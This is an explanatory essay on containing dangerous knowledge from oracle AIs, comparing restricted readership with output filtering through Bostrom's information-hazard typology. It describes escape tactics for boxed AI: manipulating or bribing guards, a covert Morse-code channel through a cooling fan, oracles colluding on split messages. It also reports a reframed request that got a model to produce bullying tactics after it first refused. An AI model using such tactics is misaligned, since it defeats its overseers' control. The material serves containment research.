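# Restricting who hears an AI's answers as a way to contain dangerous knowledge

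## What are an oracle AI and an information hazard?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arm, bank account or email address, and the person who reads its answer decides what to do next. A capable oracle could give true answers that would do harm if they spread, such as how to build a certain weapon or where a widely used piece of software is weak. Whoever runs the system can let only people they trust read the answers, or let anyone ask and withhold answers that look dangerous. The case for restricting readers depends on the claim that it protects against dangers that no inspection of the text could catch.

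### Oracles and public answerers

The oracle design appeals to safety researchers because, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) puts it, such a system can influence the world only through its user. The idea still has advocates. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) cite a recent proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would build theories to explain data and answer questions about them without pursuing goals of its own.

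An oracle that cannot act could still be harmful. If it were far more capable than any human, it might manipulate the person reading its answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists precautions against this, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers, or resetting the system after each question so that it cannot manipulate someone over a long conversation. These precautions guard against an oracle with bad aims, but they do much less to prevent harm when an honest oracle gives the asker a correct answer and the knowledge then reaches someone who uses it to hurt people.

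A public answerer is an AI system whose answers almost anyone can obtain, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and most of them do not pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* says its free tier, funded by advertising, helps keep the service available to so many people.

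ChatGPT is no longer a pure oracle. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run all the time and act without a prompt. They browse websites, watch a user's email and calendar, and pay for purchases once the user confirms. But "oracle" describes what a system can do, while "public answerer" describes who can get answers from it. A question-answering machine in a guarded building with six authorised readers is therefore an oracle but not a public answerer. A free chatbot with agents attached is a public answerer and more than an oracle, though when it only answers a question, it is in the same position as an oracle with a billion readers.

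### What counts as an information hazard

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Later writers use this definition. It covers both information that does harm directly, as when someone gives away the end of a film, and information that a person uses to cause harm.

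Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes harm from false beliefs. A patient who believes a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe may die of it, but the report is not an information hazard, and neither are the factual errors that chatbots make. Bostrom also excludes speech that does harm by being an order, such as a dictator saying "Invade that country!", because the order causes damage without revealing a dangerous fact.

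The definition concerns the risk of harm, so the term can apply even if no harm occurs. According to a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, publishing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. But there should be some specific reason to expect harm. When someone only suspects there might be a risk, the post suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard", and it advises against calling all of biology an information hazard. It also notes that people often misuse the term to mean only knowledge that harms the person who has it, although the most worrying cases involve harm to others.

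An information hazard is not necessarily worth suppressing. Bostrom catalogues ways knowledge can do harm, but deliberately does not assess how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits. He says that in many cases the best response is to act as if the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. Whether information counts as a hazard can also depend on whose point of view one takes. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that knowledge is a hazard for the criminal but probably good for everyone else.

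### Six ways of passing on something dangerous

Bostrom sorts information hazards by "mode of transfer", the form in which the information travels. One type, the *data hazard*, comes from specific details, such as those in a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can be dangerous even without a detailed plan. The idea that a nuclear fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, since they can work out the details. Sometimes a demonstration alone is enough. Once one country has exploded an atomic bomb, every other country knows that one can be built, and a project that might have looked like a gamble becomes a matter of time and money.

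An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and does not know which would work best, so anything that narrows the search helps. If a government's public debate about defence dwells on one class of weapon, an adversary who follows the debate learns where to look. The better the officials have identified their country's weaknesses, the more the adversary gains. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because people reasonably infer that whatever someone is trying to hide is worth finding. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

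In the remaining modes, much of what the audience picks up is not in the literal content. A *template hazard* arises when people can copy a pattern that nobody has written down, as when a company imitates how a more successful rival organises its staff. A *signaling hazard* comes from what an action reveals about the person who performs it. For example, an important subject that attracts cranks may go unstudied because serious academics fear looking like cranks themselves. An *evocation hazard* comes from how something is described. A vivid description of an event can set off reactions that a dry account would not.

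Bostrom classifies information hazards by effect as well as by form, with categories such as harm from adversaries and damage to social norms. A single leak might therefore be a data hazard by form and an adversary hazard by effect.

### Two ways to contain a dangerous answer

Output filtering means blocking or changing answers based on their content. Developers do this partly by training the model to refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats making the model itself safer as a first line of defence, which includes removing some hazardous material from its training data. Developers also use separate programs called classifiers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, explains that these programs check the model's inputs or outputs against the developer's policies.

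The big developers differ in how they set this up. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, Anthropic runs classifiers on its own servers that can refuse a request or stop an answer while the user is receiving it. Google's cloud service has filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, which customers can adjust. OpenAI supplies a framework for checking inputs and outputs but leaves the rules to the companies that build products on its models.

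All of these require someone to judge which content is hazardous, and in a field like biology there is no sharp line between hazardous and useful content. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions a model refuses, describes the threshold of risk as a gradient. It sets apart material close to the boundary that a model should never refuse, because legitimate researchers need it. A filter that is too strict will withhold that material, and one that is too loose will let some hazardous material through.

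Audience restriction means limiting who may read an answer, whatever it says. It relies on trusted readers, people who get access because someone has judged them unlikely to misuse the answers or pass them on. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) offers a small example from outside AI. It describes a registry of the ways attackers exploit people rather than software. The registry's descriptions of known attack patterns are open to researchers and defenders in general, since attackers already know their own methods. Its profiles of what makes a person vulnerable, such as social isolation combined with deference to authority, go only to vetted banks, telephone companies, victim support organisations and police forces, under signed agreements. A victim support worker or a fraudster could use such a profile to decide whom to call first, so the registry's managers need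 to know who holds it but need not settle whether the text itself is protective or harmful.

An AI assistant with access to a household's calendar could tell someone that the family gets back on Sunday evening. The neighbour who feeds the cat needs to know this, but, as Bostrom points out, it would also be useful to a burglar. A classifier that checked only the sentence would find nothing wrong with it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbot refusals, includes a set of questions whose risk likewise depends on who is asking. One asks which documents someone needs to prove an identity, and the study imagines it coming from either a notary preparing for a signing or an impersonator planning a theft.

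A filter can recognise that an answer contains a complete design for a nuclear weapon and block it without knowing anything about the person asking, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to get such a design from a chatbot. Restricting the audience could also contain the design, but only as long as every trusted reader kept it secret.

Most requests that worry developers fall between the calendar entry and the bomb. For example, Mattsson and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies. It declined. They then said that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them, and asked what to watch for. The model produced a list of tactics with sample remarks, which a bully could use as it stands. AI Snake Oil's essay *AI safety is not a model property* had made the general point that a model without access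 to the context of a request will help some people who mean harm and turn away others who do not.

Mattsson and colleagues test whether a cleverer answer could help only the honest asker, using simple games between a defender and an attacker, advised by an AI that knows more than either. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and each player picks a place to search. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1 and the other gets nothing; in every other case they get ½ each. Without advice, each player can expect ½. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place, the attacker joins her there half the time, and her expected payoff rises to ¾. If it tells both, they both go to the right place and her payoff is ½ again. The message is the same in both cases, but it helps the defender only if the attacker doesn't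 hear it.

Filtering the AI's answers works better in a different game. There are four equally likely situations. In two of them, a defender who knows the situation can win whatever the attacker does. In the other two, an attacker who knows the situation has the advantage. If the AI always announces the situation, it helps both sides equally and leaves the defender's expected payoff at ½. If it instead announces only the two situations that favour the defender, and otherwise gives one uninformative message, the attacker cannot tell which of his two good situations he is in. The defender's expected payoff is then ¾, even though the attacker hears every message. This works because the AI can tell from the fact itself which side it would help. The AI cannot filter the treasure's location this way, because that information is worth as much to the attacker as to the defender.

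## Did the early writers on oracles claim that a small readership makes answers safe?

If an AI's advice helps a defender only when the attacker cannot hear it, as with the hidden treasure, the obvious precaution is to keep the answers from the attacker. The early writers on oracle AI mostly assumed that only a few people would read the answers, but they did not offer this as a reason to think the answers safe. The paper that discusses a small readership most directly treats it as a danger.

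### The 2012 oracle paper

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines how to control an oracle much more intelligent than its makers. It assumes that a project team asks the questions. Citing Bostrom's typology of information hazards, the three grant that the answers may be dangerous in themselves. Section 3.1 warns of "the social consequences of a small group of humans knowing those answers", rather than recommending that the team keep the dangerous ones to itself. The worry is that such a group would gain power over everyone else.

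Their first remedy is to publish the list of questions in advance, so that outsiders can see what the team is doing. Their second is to require a nine-tenths vote, which lets any group of more than a tenth of the voters block a proposal, so a faction cannot easily take over the oracle. Their third is to ask the oracle to withhold answers that would be disruptive, a form of output filtering with the oracle itself as the filter. This works only if the oracle is honest and is a good judge of what would disrupt a society, and much of the paper is about how hard it is to be sure of an oracle's motives.

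Publishing the questions also works against secrecy. If the list includes a question about whether a certain family of viruses could spread through the air, outsiders learn what the best-informed people think is worth asking, which is an attention hazard. A team that cared mainly about containing knowledge would hide its questions along with the answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend publishing the questions, which suggests they worried more about what the team might do than about a leak.

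Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where, as in the paper, the few people who read the answers are among the risks. He argues that operators could misuse even an oracle that works exactly as its builders intended. It would give whoever controlled it great power, possibly a decisive advantage over all rivals, which they might not use for the common good. An oracle also gives its operator little protection against asking foolish questions or using the answers foolishly.

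Bostrom does not claim in his typology of information hazards that a small readership makes answers safe, either. He lists secrecy as one possible response among several, including bans and censorship, and does not endorse it. He points out that a person or a society can also put less effort into discovering and spreading certain kinds of information. If anything, his account of military research suggests that secrets are hard to keep. Spies may copy the blueprints for a country's better weapons, or the enemy may learn its new tactics by watching, and the country then has to face its own inventions in war.

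### The reader as the weak point

Others used Bostrom's typology to consider what an AI could do to the person guarding it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) took up David Chalmers's problem of how to study a superintelligent system inside a sealed environment without letting it influence the outside world. Yampolskiy calls this the AI confinement problem. He notes that Bostrom lists more than a dozen categories of hazard, and that it is easy to see how some of them could push a person into an unstable state of mind. For instance, the AI might tell a religious guard about all the contradictions he had never noticed in his religion's main text, and he might begin to doubt his beliefs and the purpose of his life.

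The contradictions in this example are real, so telling the guard about them is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. Restricting the readership does nothing to reduce this hazard, because the guard is the permitted reader. Even careful vetting can only assess what he was like before the conversation.

An AI could also corrupt a guard without upsetting him. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that restates much of this work, gives the example of an AI that offers to cure a guard's relative of an incurable disease in exchange for its freedom. A guard need not be greedy or disloyal to accept, and a kind one might be more tempted than a callous one, so it is hard to say what sort of person to select.

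The best-known evidence that a guard might give in comes from the AI-box experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explains in *Shut up and do the impossible* that people kept asking him why one couldn't build an AI and keep it isolated in a computer. The standard reply was that humans are not secure systems, and that a superintelligence would persuade someone to let it out. He created a game to demonstrate this. According to *AI boxing containment*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, one person plays a boxed AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it, and they communicate only by text chat. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI before time runs out. In Yudkowsky's games, the gatekeeper had to keep listening for at least two hours.

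Yudkowsky played the AI five times. According to the encyclopaedia entry *AI-box experiment*, he won both of the original games in 2002 and lost two of the three later ones, in which his opponents bet up to $5,000 that he would fail. Justin Corwin ran another 26 games and got out in many but not all of them.

These experiments are weak. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games had approached him, so they did not represent the people a laboratory would pick as guards. He has also kept the conversations private, so nobody else can see what worked. Yampolskiy calls the experiments unscientific and says their design aimed to show that confinement is impossible. Still, another human persuaded some people to grant a request they had intended to refuse, even though they only had to keep refusing for a couple of hours. This shows that a reader's determination to refuse does not guarantee safety. Yudkowsky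 also lost some games, which counts against the stronger claim that everybody gives in.

The gatekeepers faced an adversary who wanted something from them. A person who reads a correct answer from an honest oracle is in an easier position, because the oracle isn't pressuring them. The experiments therefore test whether trusted people stay trustworthy under skilled pressure, much less whether they can keep an ordinary secret.

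Armstrong's later paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "not particularly safe", again because of their users, who can still fall into traps, succumb to social engineering, or simply come to depend on the machine. But it holds that an oracle is strictly safer than an AI without such limits, and that an oracle's makers can add many more precautions. Armstrong and Yampolskiy reach the same judgement in *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*.

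### Shorter answers, and answers that nobody reads

Yampolskiy proposed limiting what an AI could say to its reader by asking it only what he called safe questions. These have a small set of possible answers, and a person could find the right one without the AI's help. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. If she tries the wrong one first, humanity still gets the cure, but three years later. The AI could tell her which to try first. Its answer would be a single bit, the amount of information in one yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. A group of experts would check beforehand that each question met the conditions.

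It is not clear how many worthwhile questions would pass such a strict rule, or how long people would keep to it once they saw how useful the answers were. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy says that secure long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes that the protocol will give researchers a little more time. According to the encyclopaedia article *AI capability control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly recommended that if developers knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with constrained answers and no internet access.

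Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed a more general version, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its overriding goal is to escape, and that at least one message it could send would eventually get it released. The designers restrict it to a fixed list of answers that contains no such message. If they cannot tell which messages are dangerous, they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could get it released and allow only shorter ones.

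Messages that are trusted individually can be unsafe in combination. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 different answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. Each half is short enough to be trusted, but together they make a ten-bit message that nobody has shown to be safe, and the oracles might collude to send a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the humans to settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second. For the same reason, each oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking replies.

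A short answer protects the reader from manipulation but may still reveal dangerous knowledge. If the scientist's two options were routes to a weapon instead of a cure, the same single bit would save a weapon-maker three years. An idea hazard can also fit into one bit, because the answer to "can this be done?" is yes or no.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, comes closest to making the readership matter. The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when no human reads its answer. Each question has a small, random chance of an "erasure", in which case no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it and later rewards the oracle according to how closely the answer matched what happened. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that.

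This removes the motive for manipulation because the oracle's reward depends on its answer only when nobody reads it. Suppose people ask about a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers *o*. In an erasure, the reward could be −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Without an erasure, the reward is zero whatever the oracle says, so a message that tricked its readers into releasing the oracle would gain it nothing. The best policy is therefore to report the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the answer. Since the oracle has no information about which case it is in, people get the same honest estimate when they do read the answer.

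The design requires that the oracle be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring. The scoring system must also be able to settle the question without anyone having read the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment even after an erasure. Finally, the humans must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might foresee this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

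Another limitation is that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the public hears a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its answer but stayed above zero when the answer was public. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, an oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would have had a reason to predict 10.5 for that company, which would then have earned 10.5.

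The number of readers affects the accuracy of a counterfactual oracle's answers. If three people read the prediction and do nothing that changes the company's profits, it stays correct. Once investors and customers hear it, it goes wrong. But the design's safety comes from basing the oracle's reward on answers that nobody reads, and when an answer does go to humans, the design doesn't limit who they are. If someone asked how far a modified virus would spread, a counterfactual oracle would have every incentive to reply truthfully and precisely.

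One paper in this line of work, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), does propose hiding text because the knowledge in it is dangerous. It suggests letting people practise with AI advisers, some of which are trying to make them fail. In chess the worst outcome is a lost game. But if the task were to design helpful microbes in a virtual world, a hostile adviser would do best by persuading the player to design a deadly virus that looked beneficial, so it would in effect be searching for such viruses. The paper says that knowledge of them should almost certainly never enter our world, and that it might be best to erase the advisers' strategies before any human could see them. It does not suggest sharing the knowledge with a few reliable readers instead.

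*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) counts a machine as contained only if it leaks no classified information, either in its output or through the way it computes. It defines classified information as anything that would create one of Bostrom's hazards. This demanding standard doesn't depend on who reads the output. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a related proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof leaves open whether someone could check a particular machine or answer.

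Chalmers wrote that a system from which no information leaks "is impossible, or at least pointless". If nothing about the real world may pass in either direction, the machine cannot help with any real problem. An oracle is useful only if somebody reads its answers, so its owners have to decide who may read them.

### The containment argument, reconstructed

None of these writers argues that the answers are safe as long as only the right few people read them. But anyone who restricts access to dangerous knowledge to contain it relies on something like that argument, so a full version follows. It is a reconstruction, and no single work above contains all of its premises.

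1. The answer harms other people only if it reaches someone able and willing to cause that harm.
2. Only trusted readers see the answer.
3. They neither misuse it nor pass it on.
4. Reading it does not harm or corrupt them.
5. Nobody else finds the same knowledge soon.
6. The readers' conduct does not reveal it.

Therefore, at least for a time, the answer does no harm.

The conclusion that a small readership makes an answer safe implies that the readers do no harm with the answer, that it does not harm them, that outsiders do not get it from them, and that outsiders do not get it on their own. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

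The first premise is easy to overlook because so many examples of dangerous knowledge involve a villain. But a conscientious biologist who read the design for the virus that looks beneficial could build it in the hope of curing people. Readers could therefore do harm even if they were all honest and the secret never got out. Restricting the audience might even make things worse, since a larger group of experts would have a better chance of noticing the flaw.

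If an untrusted person sees the answer, the knowledge has reached outsiders and the intended readers' good character no longer matters. The answer can simply be stolen, and a hostile AI could also leak it by a route that nobody thought to guard. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. The confinement rules in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* therefore require a supervisor to control such covert channels as well as the official one.

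A trusted reader can leak an answer to outsiders or misuse it. Misuse can do harm even if the answer stays secret, so better secrecy doesn't prevent it. Of the two risks, misuse was the one that concerned Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2012.

Answers can also harm the people who read them, and Bostrom gives examples that don't require a scheming AI. A blackmailer has no hold over a victim until the victim learns of the threat. Some knowledge also makes its owner a target, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. If only a small group knows something valuable, its members are worth bribing or kidnapping. If reading the answer merely distresses or endangers them, the claim that they come to no harm is false, but the rest of the argument can still hold. An answer that changes what they are willing to do, as with Yampolskiy's guard, also undermines the belief that they will keep the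 secret, because that belief was based on what they were like before they read it.

The argument fails once another laboratory or another AI works out the same thing, even if nobody has done anything wrong. From then on, the restriction holds back only the people who have not heard. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasted and whether anyone used it to prepare a defence.

An action usually reveals less than a leaked document. An enemy who watches an army use a new tactic learns that it exists and roughly what it achieves, but may still have to work out how to carry it out. So if the readers' conduct reveals what they have learned, outsiders may get the idea while the data stays secret. Spreading the idea is the whole danger of an idea hazard, but it may be only a small part of the danger of a blueprint.

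Even with the most reliable readers, an oracle's owners would need to know what kind of answer they were giving them. The argument is attractive because it seems to work whatever the answer says, so nobody has to separate safe biology from dangerous biology. Its premises about who sees the answer and whether they can keep a secret don't depend on what the answer says. But whether a well-meaning reader could do harm with it, whether reading it could unsettle them, and how soon someone else will find it all do.

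## Which hazards depend on who reads an answer, and which on what it says?

Bostrom sorts hazards by their effects. An adversary may gain strength, a market or social norm may break down, someone may reason badly or lose something they value, a computer system may fail, or a new technology may prove dangerous. He does not ask which of these harms a small readership would prevent. One way to find out is to keep an answer's wording fixed, change who reads it, and see whether the harm goes away. The sorting below is an inference from his definitions, and he might classify some hazards differently.

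An answer can do harm because a capable adversary learns it, because a great many people learn it, because of what it does to the reader, or because one person knows it and another does not. Some hazards fit more than one description.

### When an adversary learns something useful

An *enemy hazard* is the risk that an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information. This harm requires both useful content and a hostile reader who can use it, so either filtering the AI's outputs or restricting its audience can prevent the harm.

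Filtering an oracle's answers by content requires knowing beforehand what makes an answer dangerous, but restricting who reads them does not. Bostrom suggests that the United States might choose not to pursue electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it depends so heavily on electronics that its adversaries would gain more from such weapons than it would. A filter's designers would have to know about this imbalance to see why an answer about pulse generators was sensitive. If only six cleared engineers can read the oracle's answers, its owner can limit who learns about pulse generators without ever having considered the imbalance.

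But this advantage exists only if the owner restricts every answer, or at least every answer in some broad field. An owner who publishes most answers and reserves the dangerous ones for trusted readers must first recognise which are dangerous, as a filter must. The physics of the early twentieth century laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, but few physicists foresaw this, and a filter designed in 1925 would have let all of it through. Restricting who could read physics research could have contained it, but only by keeping the whole field, including the harmless work, from everyone else.

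A *development hazard* is the risk that progress in some field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences, whether or not any particular rivalry exists. Bostrom's examples include biology, where DNA synthesis machines are improving and the genomes of Ebola and smallpox are already public. Restriction helps if it keeps a dangerous technique away from people who would abuse it. It helps less if the technology is prone to accidents, because even careful and honest readers can cause them. Some development hazards also come from knowledge that nobody would want to contain. For example, medical advances that save infants can lead to overpopulation, but a hospital that withheld them for this reason would be letting children die.

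### When everybody knows

A *norm hazard* is the risk that information disrupts the shared expectations that sustain a useful social norm. In a country with little corruption, people may do best by being honest because they expect honesty from others. Suppose an accurate survey finds that officials take far more bribes than anyone had thought. Little changes if one criminologist reads it, but if the whole country does, some people will decide that refusing bribes is foolish, and their behaviour will give others a reason to agree. Reformers need the same figures. A filter could block all statistics on corruption, but no one could tell from the figures alone whether publishing them would lead to reform or break down the norm of honesty.

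Bostrom gives a stranger example of harm from seeing too much. Hundreds of fans driving to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a hunch that is correct two times in three. Suppose the first two turn right. The third has a hunch that the festival is to the left, but reasons that two people are less likely to be wrong than one, and follows them. Everyone behind does the same. One time in nine, the first two drivers are both wrong, so everyone gets lost and the festival is cancelled. If thick fog kept the drivers from seeing each other, about two-thirds would arrive, and the rest could find their way by the music. The drivers saw only true information, and none wished anyone harm.

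An *unveiling hazard* arises when a market or policy works only because people share some ignorance. Wealthy voters may support a social safety net partly because they cannot be sure that their grandchildren will never need it. Shared ignorance can also sustain cooperation between two people who play a game repeatedly, when each cooperates to keep the other's goodwill for later rounds. If both learn which round is the last, each has a reason to cheat in it. Because each can foresee this, neither has any goodwill to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The answer that ends their cooperation could be as short as "ten", and it would not affect the game if only a bystander read it.

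A *recognition hazard* concerns facts that people already know but can ignore as long as nobody acknowledges them. Bostrom imagines two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both know, and each may know that the other knows, but they can avoid embarrassment by pretending nothing happened. An announcement would ruin the pretence without telling either of them anything new about the event. The harm comes from making the fact common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An announcement that the two gentlemen read together might therefore do more damage than one that a thousand strangers read in private.

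Bostrom classes *embarrassment hazard*, the risk of distress or a damaged reputation when embarrassing facts come out, as a mixture of other types. It usually grows with the audience, though a single reader can be enough if that reader is one's employer. A filter can catch some embarrassing facts, such as a named person's medical records. It would have more trouble with the case he cites from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. A study found that after the committee adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. An economist's doubts about a rate rise may be embarrassing in public, but they are harmless among colleagues at the meeting, whose purpose is to discuss them.

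Attention hazards, where the danger comes from pointing people to a potent possibility, belong partly here and partly with enemy hazards. One hostile reader can do the damage, but the amount of discussion matters too, because "buzz" around an idea is a sign that the idea is promising. A filter that allows public information will pass an answer made up of facts already in libraries, even when the answer picks out the one method in a hundred that works.

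### When the answer harms its reader

A *neuropsychological hazard* comes from the way human brains happen to work. In 1997 a Japanese television cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital, although some may have been caught up in a panic rather than affected by the flashes. Controlling the content works better here than controlling the audience, because removing the flashes would have protected every child who watched, while showing the episode to fewer children would only have reduced the number who fell ill.

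The same is partly true of *biasing hazards*, in which true information leads people away from the truth by triggering a bias. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to guess higher. Even a loyal and discreet intelligence analyst could make the same mistake. Bostrom suggests presenting some information of this kind in a suitable format and context. For instance, an oracle's owners might ask the analyst to write down an estimate before seeing the oracle's.

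An *ideological hazard* arises when an idea combines with a person's other beliefs to produce a harmful result. In Bostrom's example, Bob is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture commands, but he does not know that it commands people to drink sea water. Telling him this could make him ill, whereas a historian of religion could safely learn the same fact. A filter would need information about Bob's beliefs to identify the risk. Telling Bob more might help him more than silence would, if it led him to doubt that he should obey every line.

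Some answers harm only certain readers, and the people they don't harm may not be the people one would trust with a secret. A loving description of a Bordeaux could tempt a recovering alcoholic, even a trustworthy one, to drink. Bostrom would call this a temptation hazard. Vetting readers for loyalty would not protect the alcoholic, or a religious guard whom an AI's answers might unsettle.

A *disappointment hazard* is the risk that bad news makes someone unhappy. Suppose a dying mother's son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives before she dies, she will die in despair instead of in peace. The harm comes from her reading the letter, so restricting who reads it helps only if she is excluded. It isn't obvious that she should be, since on some accounts of a good life it is worse to be ignorant of what matters most to you, even if ignorance feels better.

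Knowledge can also weaken the person who learns it by making their threats or promises less credible, which is called a *commitment hazard*. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold cannot judge when to swerve, so a rational opponent gives way. The driver loses this advantage if their sight is restored.

Even limiting an answer to one reader may not be enough. Bostrom considers a country that tries to deter an enemy by threatening to create a crisis that might, by chance, end in nuclear war. Suppose the country learns how it would really behave in such a crisis, and the enemy learns only that the country knows. If the country then makes the threat, the enemy can infer that the country probably expects no war, because otherwise it would have been less willing to take the risk. The threat loses force even though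 the enemy has never read the answer. To prevent this, the country would have to hide that it had asked.

A *knowing-too-much hazard* makes the reader a target. When Stalin's second wife killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in an allegedly unrelated trial. Silencing them would have had little point if every newspaper in Moscow had printed the true cause of death.

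Bostrom also allows for a *belief-constituted value hazard*, in which somebody's knowing something is itself the harm. On some theories of privacy, a stranger who reads someone's letters has wronged that person even if the stranger never uses the information or tells anyone. Even a trusted reader who keeps the secret would cause this kind of harm.

### When some people know and others do not

An *information asymmetry hazard* is the risk that a market fails because one party to a deal knows something the other does not. In the used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad. Buyers do not, so they offer less for every car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and mostly bad cars remain. If an oracle could inspect cars, telling only the sellers its findings would produce this problem, and telling the buyers too would solve it. Bostrom notes that in some such cases the danger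 lies in partial information and the best response may be to provide more, whereas restricting the audience withholds information from some of the people involved.

Telling everyone doesn't always prevent the harm either. Suppose a hundred people want health insurance, and ten of them will develop an illness that costs $50,000 to treat. If nobody knows which ten, a premium of $5,000 each covers the cost. If customers learn their results from a genetic test but the insurer doesn't, the ninety healthy people leave, and the insurer must charge the remaining ten the full $50,000. If the insurer sees the results too, it can charge those ten $50,000 from the start. Both sides then have the same information, but the healthy no longer have the uncertainty that made them willing to pay for the sick. Real genetic tests predict illness much less reliably than this. Bostrom points out that publicly funded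 universal health care would remove the problem without hiding anything from anyone.

A *competitiveness hazard* is the risk that a rival gains an advantage from information, even if the rival means no harm. A job applicant may lose out just because another applicant knew more. Restriction can prevent or cause this harm, depending on who may read the answers. A company that protects its trade secrets reduces the hazard to itself, but an oracle's owner who answers one company's questions and refuses its competitors creates the hazard for them.

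### The hazards compared

The table rates each control by whether it would prevent the harm if it worked as intended. The ratings assume that trusted readers don't share the answer, and that a filter checks the answer with little information about who asked.

| Hazard | What the harm depends on | Audience restriction | Output filtering | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | A hostile reader who can use the content | Can work | Can work | Taking away either the reader or the content prevents the harm, but a filter must recognise the danger |
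| Development | People building or abusing a technology | Partly | Partly | Trusted readers can have accidents, and early research may look harmless |
| Attention | An adversary noticing a potent possibility | Can work | Weak | The facts may already be public |
| Norm | Many people changing their expectations | Can work | Weak | The text may be ordinary statistics |
| Unveiling | The people affected losing their shared ignorance | Can work if it excludes them | Weak | The same fact is harmless to a bystander |
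| Recognition | People knowing that others know | Can work if they do not read it together | Weak | Everyone may know the content already |
| Embarrassment | Who finds out, and how many | Partly | Partly | One reader can be enough, but a filter can spot some private facts |
| Neuropsychological | The reader's brain and the presentation | Fewer people harmed | Can work | A safer presentation protects every reader |
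| Biasing | The reader's biases and the presentation | Fewer people harmed | Partly | Careful presentation prevents some errors |
| Ideological | The reader's other beliefs | Fewer people harmed | Weak | A filter cannot see those beliefs, and more information may help |
| Disappointment | The reader's hopes | Fewer people harmed | Weak | The news is bad only for particular people |
| Commitment | What the reader knows, and what rivals think the reader knows | Little help | Weak | The permitted reader is the one who loses bargaining power |
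| Knowing-too-much | Someone wanting to silence or punish the reader | Can make it worse | Partly | The fewer people know, the more it pays to target each one |
| Information asymmetry | One party knowing more than another | Can cause it | Weak | Telling both parties may be the cure |
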